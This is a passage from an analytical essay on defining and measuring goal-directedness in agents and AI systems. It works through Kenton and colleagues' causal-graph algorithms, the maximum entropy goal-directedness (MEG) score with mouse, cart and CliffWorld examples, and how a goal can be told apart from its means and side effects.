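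Algorithm 2 turns these results into labels. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. The rest are chance variables. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from the mechanism for the cheese to the decision rule. So the choice is the decision, getting the cheese is the goal, and position is a chance variable.

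If the experimenter had left the cheese out of her list of variables, she would have identified position as the goal. Cheese might also turn out to be a means if she added hunger to the list. A terminal edge identifies the furthest downstream variable that the mouse cares about, among those she measured.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the ball in the bowl, but their conditions seem to exclude it. Suppose the variables are the direction in which the ball starts to roll, where it ends up, and how low that place is. If someone reshapes the bowl to move its lowest point from right to left, the ball starts rolling left, which looks like adaptation. Now suppose someone always picks up the ball just after it starts to roll and puts it down at random. Its initial direction no longer affects where it ends up, but it still starts rolling left in a bowl that slopes left, because it responds to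 the slope under it whether or not rolling will get it to the bottom.

This condition has an advantage over a test for convergence because it rules out the ball, which easily passes that test. But it may be too strict for real animals. A hungry mouse might keep running toward the smell of cheese even if a hand always picked the mouse up and put it down somewhere random. The mouse would fail for the same reason as the ball, although most people would still say it was trying to get the cheese.

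### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that an experimenter who follows both algorithms will recover the correct diagram. The proof needs five assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and different agents don't share a utility.
2. Every agent chooses the decision rule with the highest expected utility, given the other agents' rules, in every situation and after every intervention.
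3. If several decision rules are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes earliest in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes, and the agent can take this into account.

The assumption about ties matters because the experimenter deliberately creates them. When $p$ is 0.5, the mouse has no reason to prefer left or right. If it happened to favour left during one series of rounds and right during another, she might think it was still responding to the position of the cheese. She would then wrongly remove the terminal edge.

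Kenton and colleagues think that the assumption about separate utilities rules out cases we might care about, and that the other assumptions are more benign. That may be true in a simulation, where a programmer can set $p$ and $q$ to any value and run the mouse a million times. Outside simulations, unlimited intervention is very hard to achieve. Algorithm 1 requires the experimenter to hold each variable fixed in turn, so she would have to impose decision rules on the mouse as well as change the ice and the cheese. She would also have to make sure that the mouse noticed every change.

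Assuming perfect choice is just as unrealistic. A living mouse might go to the better side four times in five, or take a long time to give up an old habit. A shift in that proportion would still be good evidence that the mouse cared about the cheese, but the proof doesn't cover imperfect choices.

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a decision. The experimenter must have measured the agent's goal, or an intermediate step towards it, and the agent must care about what she measured enough for it to affect what the agent does. She must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. These conditions are much easier to meet, but they allow false positives, in which the algorithm labels something as a decision when it isn't one.

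The full proof avoids false positives partly by assuming that the system consists of agents with goals and that nothing else in the system produces terminal edges (the fourth assumption). It therefore shows that the method recovers the goals of ideal agents, but not that anything that passes the tests must be an agent.

### Actors, critics and shared goals

The method can find more than one agent inside what looks like a single system. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One common design has two parts. The *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action, and the *actor* chooses an action on the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor's goal as choosing an action that the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal as making accurate predictions. If $R$ is the reward and $Y$ is the critic's prediction for the action chosen,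 the critic's utility is

$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for going left and 2 for going right. The actor goes left and the reward is only 3, so $W = -4$. The critic can do better by lowering its prediction for left to 3, and left is still the higher-rated action.

The experimenter changes the environment so that going left earns nothing. If she holds the critic's rule fixed, as Algorithm 1 requires, the actor keeps going left because the critic's prediction for left hasn't changed. If she lets the critic learn, that prediction falls to 0 and the actor switches to the right. So the environment affects the actor's rule only through the critic's. Because their terminal edges aren't connected, the actor and critic count as two agents with different utilities under Algorithm 2.

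Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward itself as its utility, although the whole program behaves as if it were pursuing reward. An experimenter who measured fewer variables, leaving out the critic's predictions, would find a single agent that tries to influence the state of the environment and the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail. The goal therefore depends on whether the system being described is the actor, the critic or the pair.

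A third description, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out, is a reasonable-looking but misleading diagram in which only the critic is an agent. A standard analysis of that diagram would suggest that the program isn't trying to influence the environment or the reward. Running the experiments would prevent this mistake by showing that the actor is an agent too.

Mechanism variables can reveal another kind of influence that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. Some researchers worried that an online content recommender might push people toward extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. They proposed scoring it by the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not by actual clicks. An analysis of the ordinary diagram suggested that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers usually fit such a model to past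 clicks. If people's opinions started responding differently to recommendations, the click data would change, then the model's predictions, and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret this chain as goal-directed influence on the user. The chain disappears if the engineers obtain the predictions in some other way, but the ordinary diagram doesn't show that difference.

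Algorithm 2 wrongly treats agents that share a goal as one agent. In an *assistance game*, for example, a human and a robot have the same utility, but only the human knows what it is, and the robot learns about it by watching the human. Terminal edges connect all of their decisions to the same utility, so the algorithm does not separate the human from the robot. It still correctly identifies what they are pursuing.

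Algorithm 2 can miss an agent whose action doesn't affect its own utility. Suppose a woman praises her neighbour whenever he mows her lawn. Each act of praise comes too late to affect how the lawn looks, but her decision rule does affect it, because expecting praise gives him a reason to mow. In a case with this structure, Algorithm 2 labels both the decision and the utility as chance variables, so it identifies neither the agent nor its goal.

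### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat is purposeful by the cyberneticians' definition, because the difference between the room's temperature and the setting controls what the thermostat does. Orseau and colleagues considered it borderline, since its goal takes about as long to state as its rule. The thermostat by itself isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

To test whether a thermostat is an agent, Kenton and colleagues consider changing its heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't change its rule. It still switches the heater on when the room gets too cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created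 it is an agent.

The same experiment gives the same result for the cart. Suppose someone reverses its steering, so each correction turns it the wrong way. If the cart starts 10 degrees off course and corrects by half the error each time, the error grows to 15 degrees and then 22.5. The cart turns away from the lamp, and nothing in it changes its steering rule.

Yet the cart recovered from every shove. A shove changes where the cart is but not what turning right does, whereas reversing the steering changes the effect of turning. A thermostat can cope even with some changes to what its actions do. If someone replaces its heater with a weaker one, the thermostat follows the same rule but leaves the heater on for longer, and the room still warms up. So a system can have a wide basin and withstand many perturbations without being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

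Including the designers in the system may also change which goal the experimenter finds. Suppose customers started to prefer cold houses. The designers would build thermostats that kept rooms cold, while an existing thermostat would keep heating the room to its setting. The experiments might show that the designers and thermostat together are pursuing sales, and that a warm room is only a means to that end. That is a reasonable answer to a question about the company, but someone wondering why the heating has just come on wants to know about the thermostat.

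Adding the creation process also brings back the earlier difficulty about the workshop cart and its accidental twin. Only the workshop cart would belong to an agent, because its builder would have built it differently if the steering had worked differently. No test of the carts themselves would reveal this difference.

### Is a frozen policy an agent?

Engineers often train a reinforcement-learning program and then freeze it, so that its decision rule, or policy, no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues treat this case like the thermostat. In general, the frozen policy isn't an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

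A frozen policy may not have the same goal as the process that trained it. Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse with the cheese always on the right, freeze its policy, and then move the cheese to the left. If the mouse keeps going right, we have little reason to say that the frozen policy's goal is cheese. The training process would have responded to the move, so cheese is a better description of the training process's goal.

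But this also shows why we can't just study the training process instead of the policy. Someone who attributed the training process's goal to the frozen mouse would wrongly expect it to go left. Anyone affected by a trained system needs to know what the policy itself will do, and saying that the policy isn't an agent doesn't answer that question.

An agent with a frozen policy can also respond to new information. Suppose the engineers train a mouse with many values of $p$ and $q$, shown on a sign beside the grid, and then freeze its policy. When they change both the cheese and the sign, the mouse reads the new numbers and goes left. The policy already specified what to do for each sign, so the mouse can adapt to what its actions would now achieve without any change to the policy. It also adapts faster than a mouse that has to learn from repeated failure.

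Richens and Everitt (2024) study systems of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They distinguish adapting by retraining in the changed environment from adapting by applying what one already knows. In their framework, the agent's decision rule takes a description of the change as an input. By this standard, some frozen policies adapt and others don't. This seems more acceptable than ruling out all frozen policies, and it is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' claim, which was only about what holds in general.

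MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to each kind of change. They borrow Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. People might adapt to a reversed heater as soon as someone told them, a mouse after many trials, and a thermostat only if its manufacturer redesigned it.

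Richens and Everitt also prove that if an agent keeps its *regret* low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, then in almost all cases an analyst can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decision rules. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the reconstruction is exact. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

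We don't have to assume that a system has beliefs before using these experiments to identify its goal. But if the result extends to systems like the mouse, a system that adapted well to enough different changes would have to contain as much information as a causal model of its world, which is at least similar to having beliefs about it.

The proof doesn't yet cover the mouse. It applies only to tasks in which the decision affects utility without first changing the environment, such as classifying an image, whereas the mouse's choice matters only because it changes the mouse's position. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases. They also assume that the analyst already knows the agent's utility function, so the theorem can be used to recover what the agent knows but can't by itself be used to identify its goal.

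### Who decides what counts as a decision rule?

Kenton and colleagues' method begins with variables that someone has already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In a comment on their Alignment Forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey argues that a real physical system doesn't come with this division. We have to decide what counts as a policy before we can run the experiments. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as one.

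Carey also points out that an action can't change the rule that produced it, because the rule came first. The rule can respond only to something earlier that carries information about what the action will do. So we also have to decide which earlier causes count as representing the action's effects. An ant that joins a fight may be responding to a scent, and it isn't obvious whether the scent represents a threat to the queen or just triggers the behaviour. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. If he is correct, the method depends on judgements about representation that an outcome-based approach was supposed to avoid.

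In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed that the method relies on a division of variables, but replied that repeating a situation produces this division naturally. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. How the machines pay out affects the reward in one round, and that reward affects the program's decision rule in the next. If we leave the earlier round out of the graph, an arrow runs straight from the payout mechanism to the decision rule. This arrow only summarises what the program has learned from the past, though it looks as if the future were affecting the present.

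This test works well for anything that learns over many rounds, but a reflex doesn't learn that way. The author answered that our reflexes would be different if we had evolved in a different world, so they reflect "an agentic decision by evolution". The same is probably true of the ant's behaviour. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. That distinction seems worth keeping, since without it nearly every useful feature of an organism would count as part of an agent. For example, a bird's beak would presumably have evolved differently if the seeds it eats had been harder, but few people would call its shape a decision.

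Roman Leventov objects in his comments on the paper that the slot-machine example lets the decision rule change only between rounds. People can change their rules in the middle of a round because of a single event, and other people can anticipate that they will. An experimenter who assumed that the rules stayed fixed during a round might mistake a change of rule for an ordinary action under the old rule. Leventov also argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and we can observe it only through the variable it controls.

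In response to worries about practicality, the same author acknowledged that we can't automatically find every agent in an environment, at least not yet. He thinks the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes claims about agents and their incentives more precise. A programmer can run them on the simulated mouse. For an ant, we can describe the experiments that would distinguish its possible goals, but someone would still have to find a way to change what the ant's fighting achieves and let the ant find out.

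## How strong is the evidence that a system pursues a given target?

Kenton and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a mouse that goes toward the cheese only four times in five, but that mouse's behaviour is still some evidence of its goal. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring the strength of such evidence with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They follow Dennett in treating a goal as something we may attribute to a system when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

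### The most random way to succeed

A utility function alone doesn't determine what an imperfect agent will do. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action most of the time and otherwise errs at random. MacDermott and colleagues instead assume as little as possible beyond the agent's level of success, by taking the most random behaviour that achieves each level.

*Entropy* measures randomness. It is highest when every option is equally likely and zero when the choice is certain. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the cheese is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and a mouse that can see it gets it in 80 per cent of trials. The mouse might go the right way with probability 0.8 wherever the cheese is, which gives an entropy of 0.50. Or it might always find cheese on the left but find cheese on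 the right only 60 per cent of the time, which gives the same success rate but an average entropy of 0.34. Wanting cheese gives us no reason to expect the second behaviour's bias toward the left, so the model of a cheese-seeking mouse leaves that bias out.

There is one such model for every level of success the mouse could attain, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. The analyst picks the one that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, and subtracts what she could have achieved by guessing:

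$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the system's actual decision rule, and $U$ is the utility function under test.
- $\Pi_U$ is the set of most random decision rules, one or more for each attainable level of success at $U$, and $\pi^m$ is a member of that set.
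- $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes when it makes that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually observes and does.

The first logarithm is higher when the model gives more probability to the choice the system made. The second is the score for guessing.

### A mouse that is right four times in five

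Suppose the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The most random rules then all have the form

$$P(\text{toward the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the model mouse tosses a coin. As $\beta$ rises it goes toward the cheese more reliably, and if $\beta$ is negative it tends to go away.

The real mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The model matches this when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \log 2$. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is

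$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Guessing gives $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, so MEG is $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$. A model that assigns a 90 per cent probability to the mouse being right would gain only 0.15 over guessing. One that assigns 100 per cent would score $-\infty$, because it gives zero probability to errors that do occur. In general, the best $\beta$ makes the model's expected utility equal to the real system's, which here is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

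The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

| Probability of going toward the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

One can read a score as evidence that the system pursues the goal rather than acting by chance. If the mouse goes toward the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the best cheese-seeking model makes that sequence about 47 times as probable as coin tossing does. If it goes toward the cheese in all 20, the ratio is about a million.

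These ratios slightly overstate the evidence for the goal, because the analyst chooses $\beta$ after seeing the trials. For the same reason, averaging over recorded runs must give an estimate of MEG that is biased slightly upward, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. A coin-tossing mouse has a true score of 0, but in 20 trials it will often go toward the cheese 12 times, which gives an estimate of 0.02, and no estimate can fall below 0 to balance this. The error shrinks with more trials, so it matters only for short records.

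### Rescaling, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that they think any such measure should have.

Rescaling the utilities makes no difference, because doubling them halves the best-fitting $\beta$. The older method that MEG adapts often lacks this property, because analysts insert a utility function directly, which amounts to fixing $\beta$ at 1. For a mouse that never errs, the average log probability is then −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so doubling the utilities makes the mouse look more interested in cheese.

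The same result holds if we multiply the utilities by a negative number, which turns a liking for cheese into an aversion. The table is therefore symmetrical, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always gets it. This makes sense because a mouse that misses the cheese every time, when tossing a coin would have found it half the time, is probably not missing it by accident. But someone who wants to know the mouse's goal also has to check whether $\beta$ is positive or negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, which is already negative when performance is worse than random.

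The score is also always between 0 and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each choice. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions, and 13.9 for ten choices among four directions. A clumsy rat in a long maze can therefore score higher than a perfect mouse in a two-way box, because the maze provides more chances to observe evidence. A system is sure to reach the maximum if it follows the only best rule or the only worst one. If many rules are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence, because it is more likely to happen by luck.

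Finally, the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. If the mouse gets the same expected utility whatever it does, the most random rule that does equally well is to toss a coin, so the goal predicts the mouse's behavior no better than guessing.

These properties partly answer the worry that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. On the icy floor, the mouse reaches its chosen side only 75 per cent of the time. If it always chooses the side with the cheese, it still scores 0.69, because MEG depends on its choices and not on how often they succeed. Likewise, a cart with flat tyres needn't lose any of its score. But a mouse with a poor sense of smell would lose some, because it would choose the wrong side more often however much it wanted the cheese.

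### Searching for the utility function

The analyst may not have a particular utility function in mind. She may suspect, for example, that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. If she suspects that the system cares about certain *target variables*, the class contains every utility function defined on those variables.

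The target variables must include something the system's decisions affect, or the score will be zero. They can also include things it doesn't affect, such as an instruction. Suppose a rat has learned to take the cheese after a high tone and leave it after a low one, and each tone sounds half the time. If the only target variable is whether the rat gets the cheese, it scores 0, because it seems to take or leave the cheese at random. If the analyst adds the tone as a target variable, the rat scores 0.69.

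For systems that make a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the model's choices backwards from the final step. They then raise $\beta$ if the real system gets more utility than the model and lower it if the system gets less. When the utility function is unknown, they represent it with a neural network, which they also adjust to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck at a utility function that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the result is only a lower bound.

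### Walking beside a cliff

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent up one more square than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

One experiment varied how well the agent behaved. Its decision rule took the best action except for a proportion $\varepsilon$ of random moves.

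| $\varepsilon$ | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores correctly fall to almost zero as the agent's moves become random, so the search isn't finding patterns in noise here. If no goal predicts the moves better than chance, searching through more goals doesn't help.

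The top row is more surprising, because an agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the true reward in the other experiment. It seems that making 10 per cent of the moves random removes most of the score. One possible reason is that some of these moves go toward the cliff. MEG's model agents make a mistake less often when it loses more utility, whereas this agent errs equally often however much it loses. The analyst has to use a low $\beta$ to allow for its steps toward the cliff, which also makes her predictions of its good moves worse. If so, a system can score poorly for the goal that its designers gave it because its worst mistakes are as frequent as its minor ones. The search found a utility function that scored more than ten times higher than the true reward, perhaps because those mistakes lose less utility under it.

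The other experiment used only optimal agents but made the goal easier. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, and calculated the best decision rule for each. The margins in the last column are their two-sigma error bars, as results vary because the search starts from random settings.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found by the search |
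|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Widening the goal region roughly halves the true reward's score, although the score rises a little from three squares to four. Doing well is less impressive when more decision rules do well. As the region widens, the search still finds utility functions that score above 30. With one goal square, the best score it found was only 34.3, while the true reward scores 37.8, so the search can miss the best utility function.

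MacDermott and colleagues explain the gap between the columns by where the agents go. With four goal squares, the optimal agent always heads for the same nearby part of the region. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts this behavior more sharply than the true reward does, because fewer decision rules would satisfy it.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify a goal by choosing the highest-scoring utility function. The agent's decision rule was optimal for reaching any of four squares, but the best-scoring hypothesis is that it wants only some of them. With four squares, their scores differ by 16.5, so the utility function found by the search makes a typical run about 15 million times as probable as the true reward does. Orseau and colleagues' method would let an analyst treat the wider goal as more plausible beforehand, but that preference would have to be enormous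 to outweigh the evidence.

A high MEG after a search is good evidence that behaviour is aimed at something among the chosen variables, but much weaker evidence about what. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in some cases a means must score at least as high as the goal it serves. Suppose a woman would be happy with bread from any of four bakeries but always goes to the nearest. "She wants bread from that bakery" predicts her mornings better than "she wants bread". When the bakery closes for August and she walks to the next one, we learn that the broader description was right. Observing more ordinary mornings would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

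### What the analyst needs

Kenton and colleagues require experiments like closing the bakery, which MEG doesn't include. But with MEG, the analyst doesn't have to divide variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included. MEG is the same for both models, though it still depends on which target variables the analyst chooses.

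She also can't calculate it just by watching the system, because finding the most random decision rule for each level of success requires knowing what the system would have achieved by choosing differently. She needs to be able to run other decision rules in the same environment and measure the results, which is easy in CliffWorld but hard for an ant. She doesn't need an explicit causal graph. The calculation may also become too slow in larger environments. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and describe them as preliminary.

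I think the most serious limit of MEG is that it measures prediction only in the situations the system actually meets. If the cheese is always on the right, the wind-up toy that always heads right scores 0.69 for getting cheese, exactly like a perfect mouse. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the same toy scores 0. Even in the same environment, two agents whose rules differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of a grid, where they never face the same decisions again. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under interventions as well, because a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a spurious one may have worked only because it was correlated with the true goal. They leave this to future work.

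### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard offer three counterexamples to defining goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. In each, pursuing the goal looks the same as behaving at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the case of the mouse in a grid without cheese that, without some qualification, any agent would count as directed toward anything outside its influence. The zero-influence property supplies that qualification. The mouse scores 0 because none of its choices affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are tied.

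This reply is correct but weaker than they suggest. The property prevents a false positive, in which a wandering mouse counts as a cheese-seeker, but not a false negative, in which a mouse desperately searching for cheese also scores 0. The empty grid alone can't distinguish the two mice, but an analyst could include grids that contain cheese, where a thorough search would find it more often than wandering does.

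In the *cheese-craving stone* example, a stone replaces the mouse in a grid that contains cheese. The stone can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are identical. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence property may already deal with this case, and it clearly does. The upper bound gives the same answer, because a stone with one option can score at most $\log 1 = 0$. This score would be a false negative only if the stone really did crave cheese.

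In the remaining example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 when the decision has no causal path to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this property might or might not help here, depending on how we formalise the case. The mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility, and an analyst might well draw a causal path to the utility through the mouse's position. But the proof uses only the fact that every decision rule achieves the same expected utility, which is true here with or without the path, so the score for ending up in the hole is still 0. It could be positive only if the analyst changed the utility function, for instance to reward falling in sooner.

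Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might also help with the stone and the black hole. The measure compares an agent's performance with the best it could do by fully using its capabilities, so an agent that is bad at measuring blocks can still count as fully goal-directed if it builds the best tower it can. But the measure doesn't obviously settle these cases, because the stone fits the descriptions of both a score of 1 (full use of one's capabilities) and a score of 0 (random performance).

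MEG can give a goal the highest possible score even when the agent's choice barely affects the outcome. Suppose the black hole is slightly weaker, so that the mouse always falls in if it goes right but has one chance in a thousand of escaping if it goes left. A mouse that always goes right now gets the maximum score of 0.69 for falling into the hole, and so does the wind-up toy. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, so $\beta$ can grow until the model predicts the choice with near certainty, however small the effect. The score drops to 0 only when the effect is exactly zero. If the escape route stays on the left, an analyst will find the strongest possible evidence for a goal that the toy doesn't have. She could expose the toy by moving the escape route from side to side.

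## Can a goal be told apart from side effects?

Moving the escape route reveals that the wind-up toy has no goal, because going right no longer makes it fall into the hole. Side effects raise a similar difficulty for systems that do have goals. A cart that reliably reaches its goal also reliably produces the side effects of reaching it, so we can't tell from convergence which of these outcomes the cart was pursuing.

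A side effect may be more robust than the goal. A cart trying to reach a lamp will fail if it is shut in a cupboard, but its battery will still run down if its wheels keep turning. An observer who took the most robust outcome to be the goal would conclude that the cart was trying to drain its battery.

### Means, consequences and by-products

Suppose the cart's goal is in fact a high reading on its light sensor, and someone adds a buzzer that sounds whenever the reading is high. Every successful run then has several other robust outcomes, which are related to the goal in different ways:

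- Being near the lamp is a *means*, because it causes the high reading.
- The buzz is a *consequence* of the goal. The high reading causes it, but the cart would drive to the lamp without it.
- The warm chassis and the low battery are *by-products*. Being near the lamp warms the chassis and driving drains the battery, but neither of these leads to a high reading.

Consequences and by-products are both side effects. The observer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are side effects, which are means and which is the goal, and the classification changes with the goal. If the cart's goal were the buzz, the high reading would be a means, but if its goal were warmth, the high reading would be a by-product of getting close to the lamp.

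### Why MEG can't settle it

Suppose each light reading $T$ goes with exactly one chassis temperature $S$, so that $S = f(T)$ and $f$ is one-to-one. For any utility function $U$ over readings, we can define a utility function over temperatures by $U'(s) = U(f^{-1}(s))$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U'(S)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(T)] \quad \text{for every decision rule } \pi,$$

$$\text{so} \quad \Pi_{U'} = \Pi_U \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MEG}_{U'}(\pi) = \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

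Every decision rule does equally well by both utility functions, so the most random rule at each level of success is the same for both, and so is the score. A cart that chooses between two directions and turns toward the lamp four times in five scores 0.19 for both light and warmth. Watching it for longer in the same room will not show which of the two is its goal.

A means can score higher than the goal it serves. In Theorem 4.1, MacDermott and colleagues consider a variable that screens the decision off from the target, so that once we know the variable's value, the decision tells us nothing more about the target. They prove that the system scores at least as high for this variable as for the target.

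The proof assigns each value of the means the average utility it leads to. For example, the mouse on the icy floor can't see the cheese, which is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so standing on the right gets a utility of 0.9 and standing on the left gets 0.1. Every decision rule then has the same expected utility whether we define utility by cheese or by position, so every model of a cheese-seeking mouse is also a model of a mouse that prefers the right-hand square. The analyst can also try other preferences about squares, so the best score for position can't be lower than the best score for cheese.

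A side effect can score much higher than the goal. Suppose a woman always buys bread at the nearest of four bakeries but could also walk to a bookshop, so she has five options. The best model of someone who only wants bread gives each bakery a probability of one quarter, so the score for bread is $\log 5 - \log 4 \approx 0.22$. The score for visiting that particular bakery is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

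Choosing the highest score therefore favours outcomes early in the causal chain. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, every deterministic decision rule gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is expressive enough. They also see an advantage in the theorem. When it applies, an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an analyst can find evidence of a goal without following its effects far into the future.

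The theorem doesn't apply when the goal requires different means in different circumstances. If a cheese-seeking mouse can see the cheese, and the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse stands on the left as often as on the right. It scores 0 for position and 0.69 for cheese. So even an analyst who uses only MEG can sometimes separate a means from a goal by varying the circumstances so that the same goal requires different means.

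### Cutting one link at a time

An experimenter can separate these cases by looking for terminal edges, which show that a decision rule responds to a variable for its own sake. This requires changing how the outcomes depend on one another.

Suppose a cart that can learn starts each round in the middle of a corridor and chooses to drive left or right. A lamp at the left end gives the cart's light sensor a high reading, which sets off a buzzer. One cart's goal is to reach the left end itself, another's is to get a high reading, and a third's is to hear the buzzer. All three drive left until the experimenter makes one of the following changes and keeps it in place for many rounds.

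| Change | Wants the left end | Wants a high reading | Wants the buzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the steering | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Reverse the steering, with both ends equally bright | Adapts | No reason to adapt | No reason to adapt |
| Move the lamp to the right end | Stays with the left end | Follows the lamp | Follows the lamp |
| Move the lamp, with the buzzer disconnected | Stays with the left end | Follows the lamp | No reason to follow |
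| Make the buzzer sound only when the reading is low | Stays with the left end | Stays with the lamp | Goes to the dark end |

The cart whose goal is a high reading adapts when the steering changes, so its decision rule responds to how its choices affect its position. It stops adapting once both ends are equally bright, which shows that position is only a means. It ignores the change to the buzzer, so the buzz is a consequence that plays no part in its choice. It still follows the lamp after the experimenter disconnects the buzzer.

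She needs one more check before she can call the edge from the reading "terminal". After every choice, she carries the cart to a randomly chosen end. If the cart had been following the lamp for the sake of the reading, it now has no reason to prefer either direction and should stop responding to the lamp's position.

These experiments require separate control over how the choice determines the position, how the position determines the reading, and how the reading determines the buzz. If the sensor and the buzzer were a single sealed component, she couldn't change the buzzer's wiring. A cart whose goal was light and a cart whose goal was the buzz would then behave identically in every experiment she could still run.

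### A cool lamp, a mirror and a bulb

In the original room, the cart may be seeking warmth, the lamp itself, or light. The experimenter can start by replacing the hot lamp with an equally bright cool one. She should also put a heater that gives off no light in the opposite corner, because otherwise a cart that wanted warmth would have no warmer place to go and might keep visiting the lamp out of habit.

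Suppose the cart drives to the cool lamp. She learns almost nothing about its goal from the first run, because a warmth-seeker that had learned that light means warmth would also go there, falsely believing the lamp was warm. Once it has had a chance to learn about the change, a warmth-seeker should go to the heater, so a cart that keeps going to the lamp is probably not after warmth.

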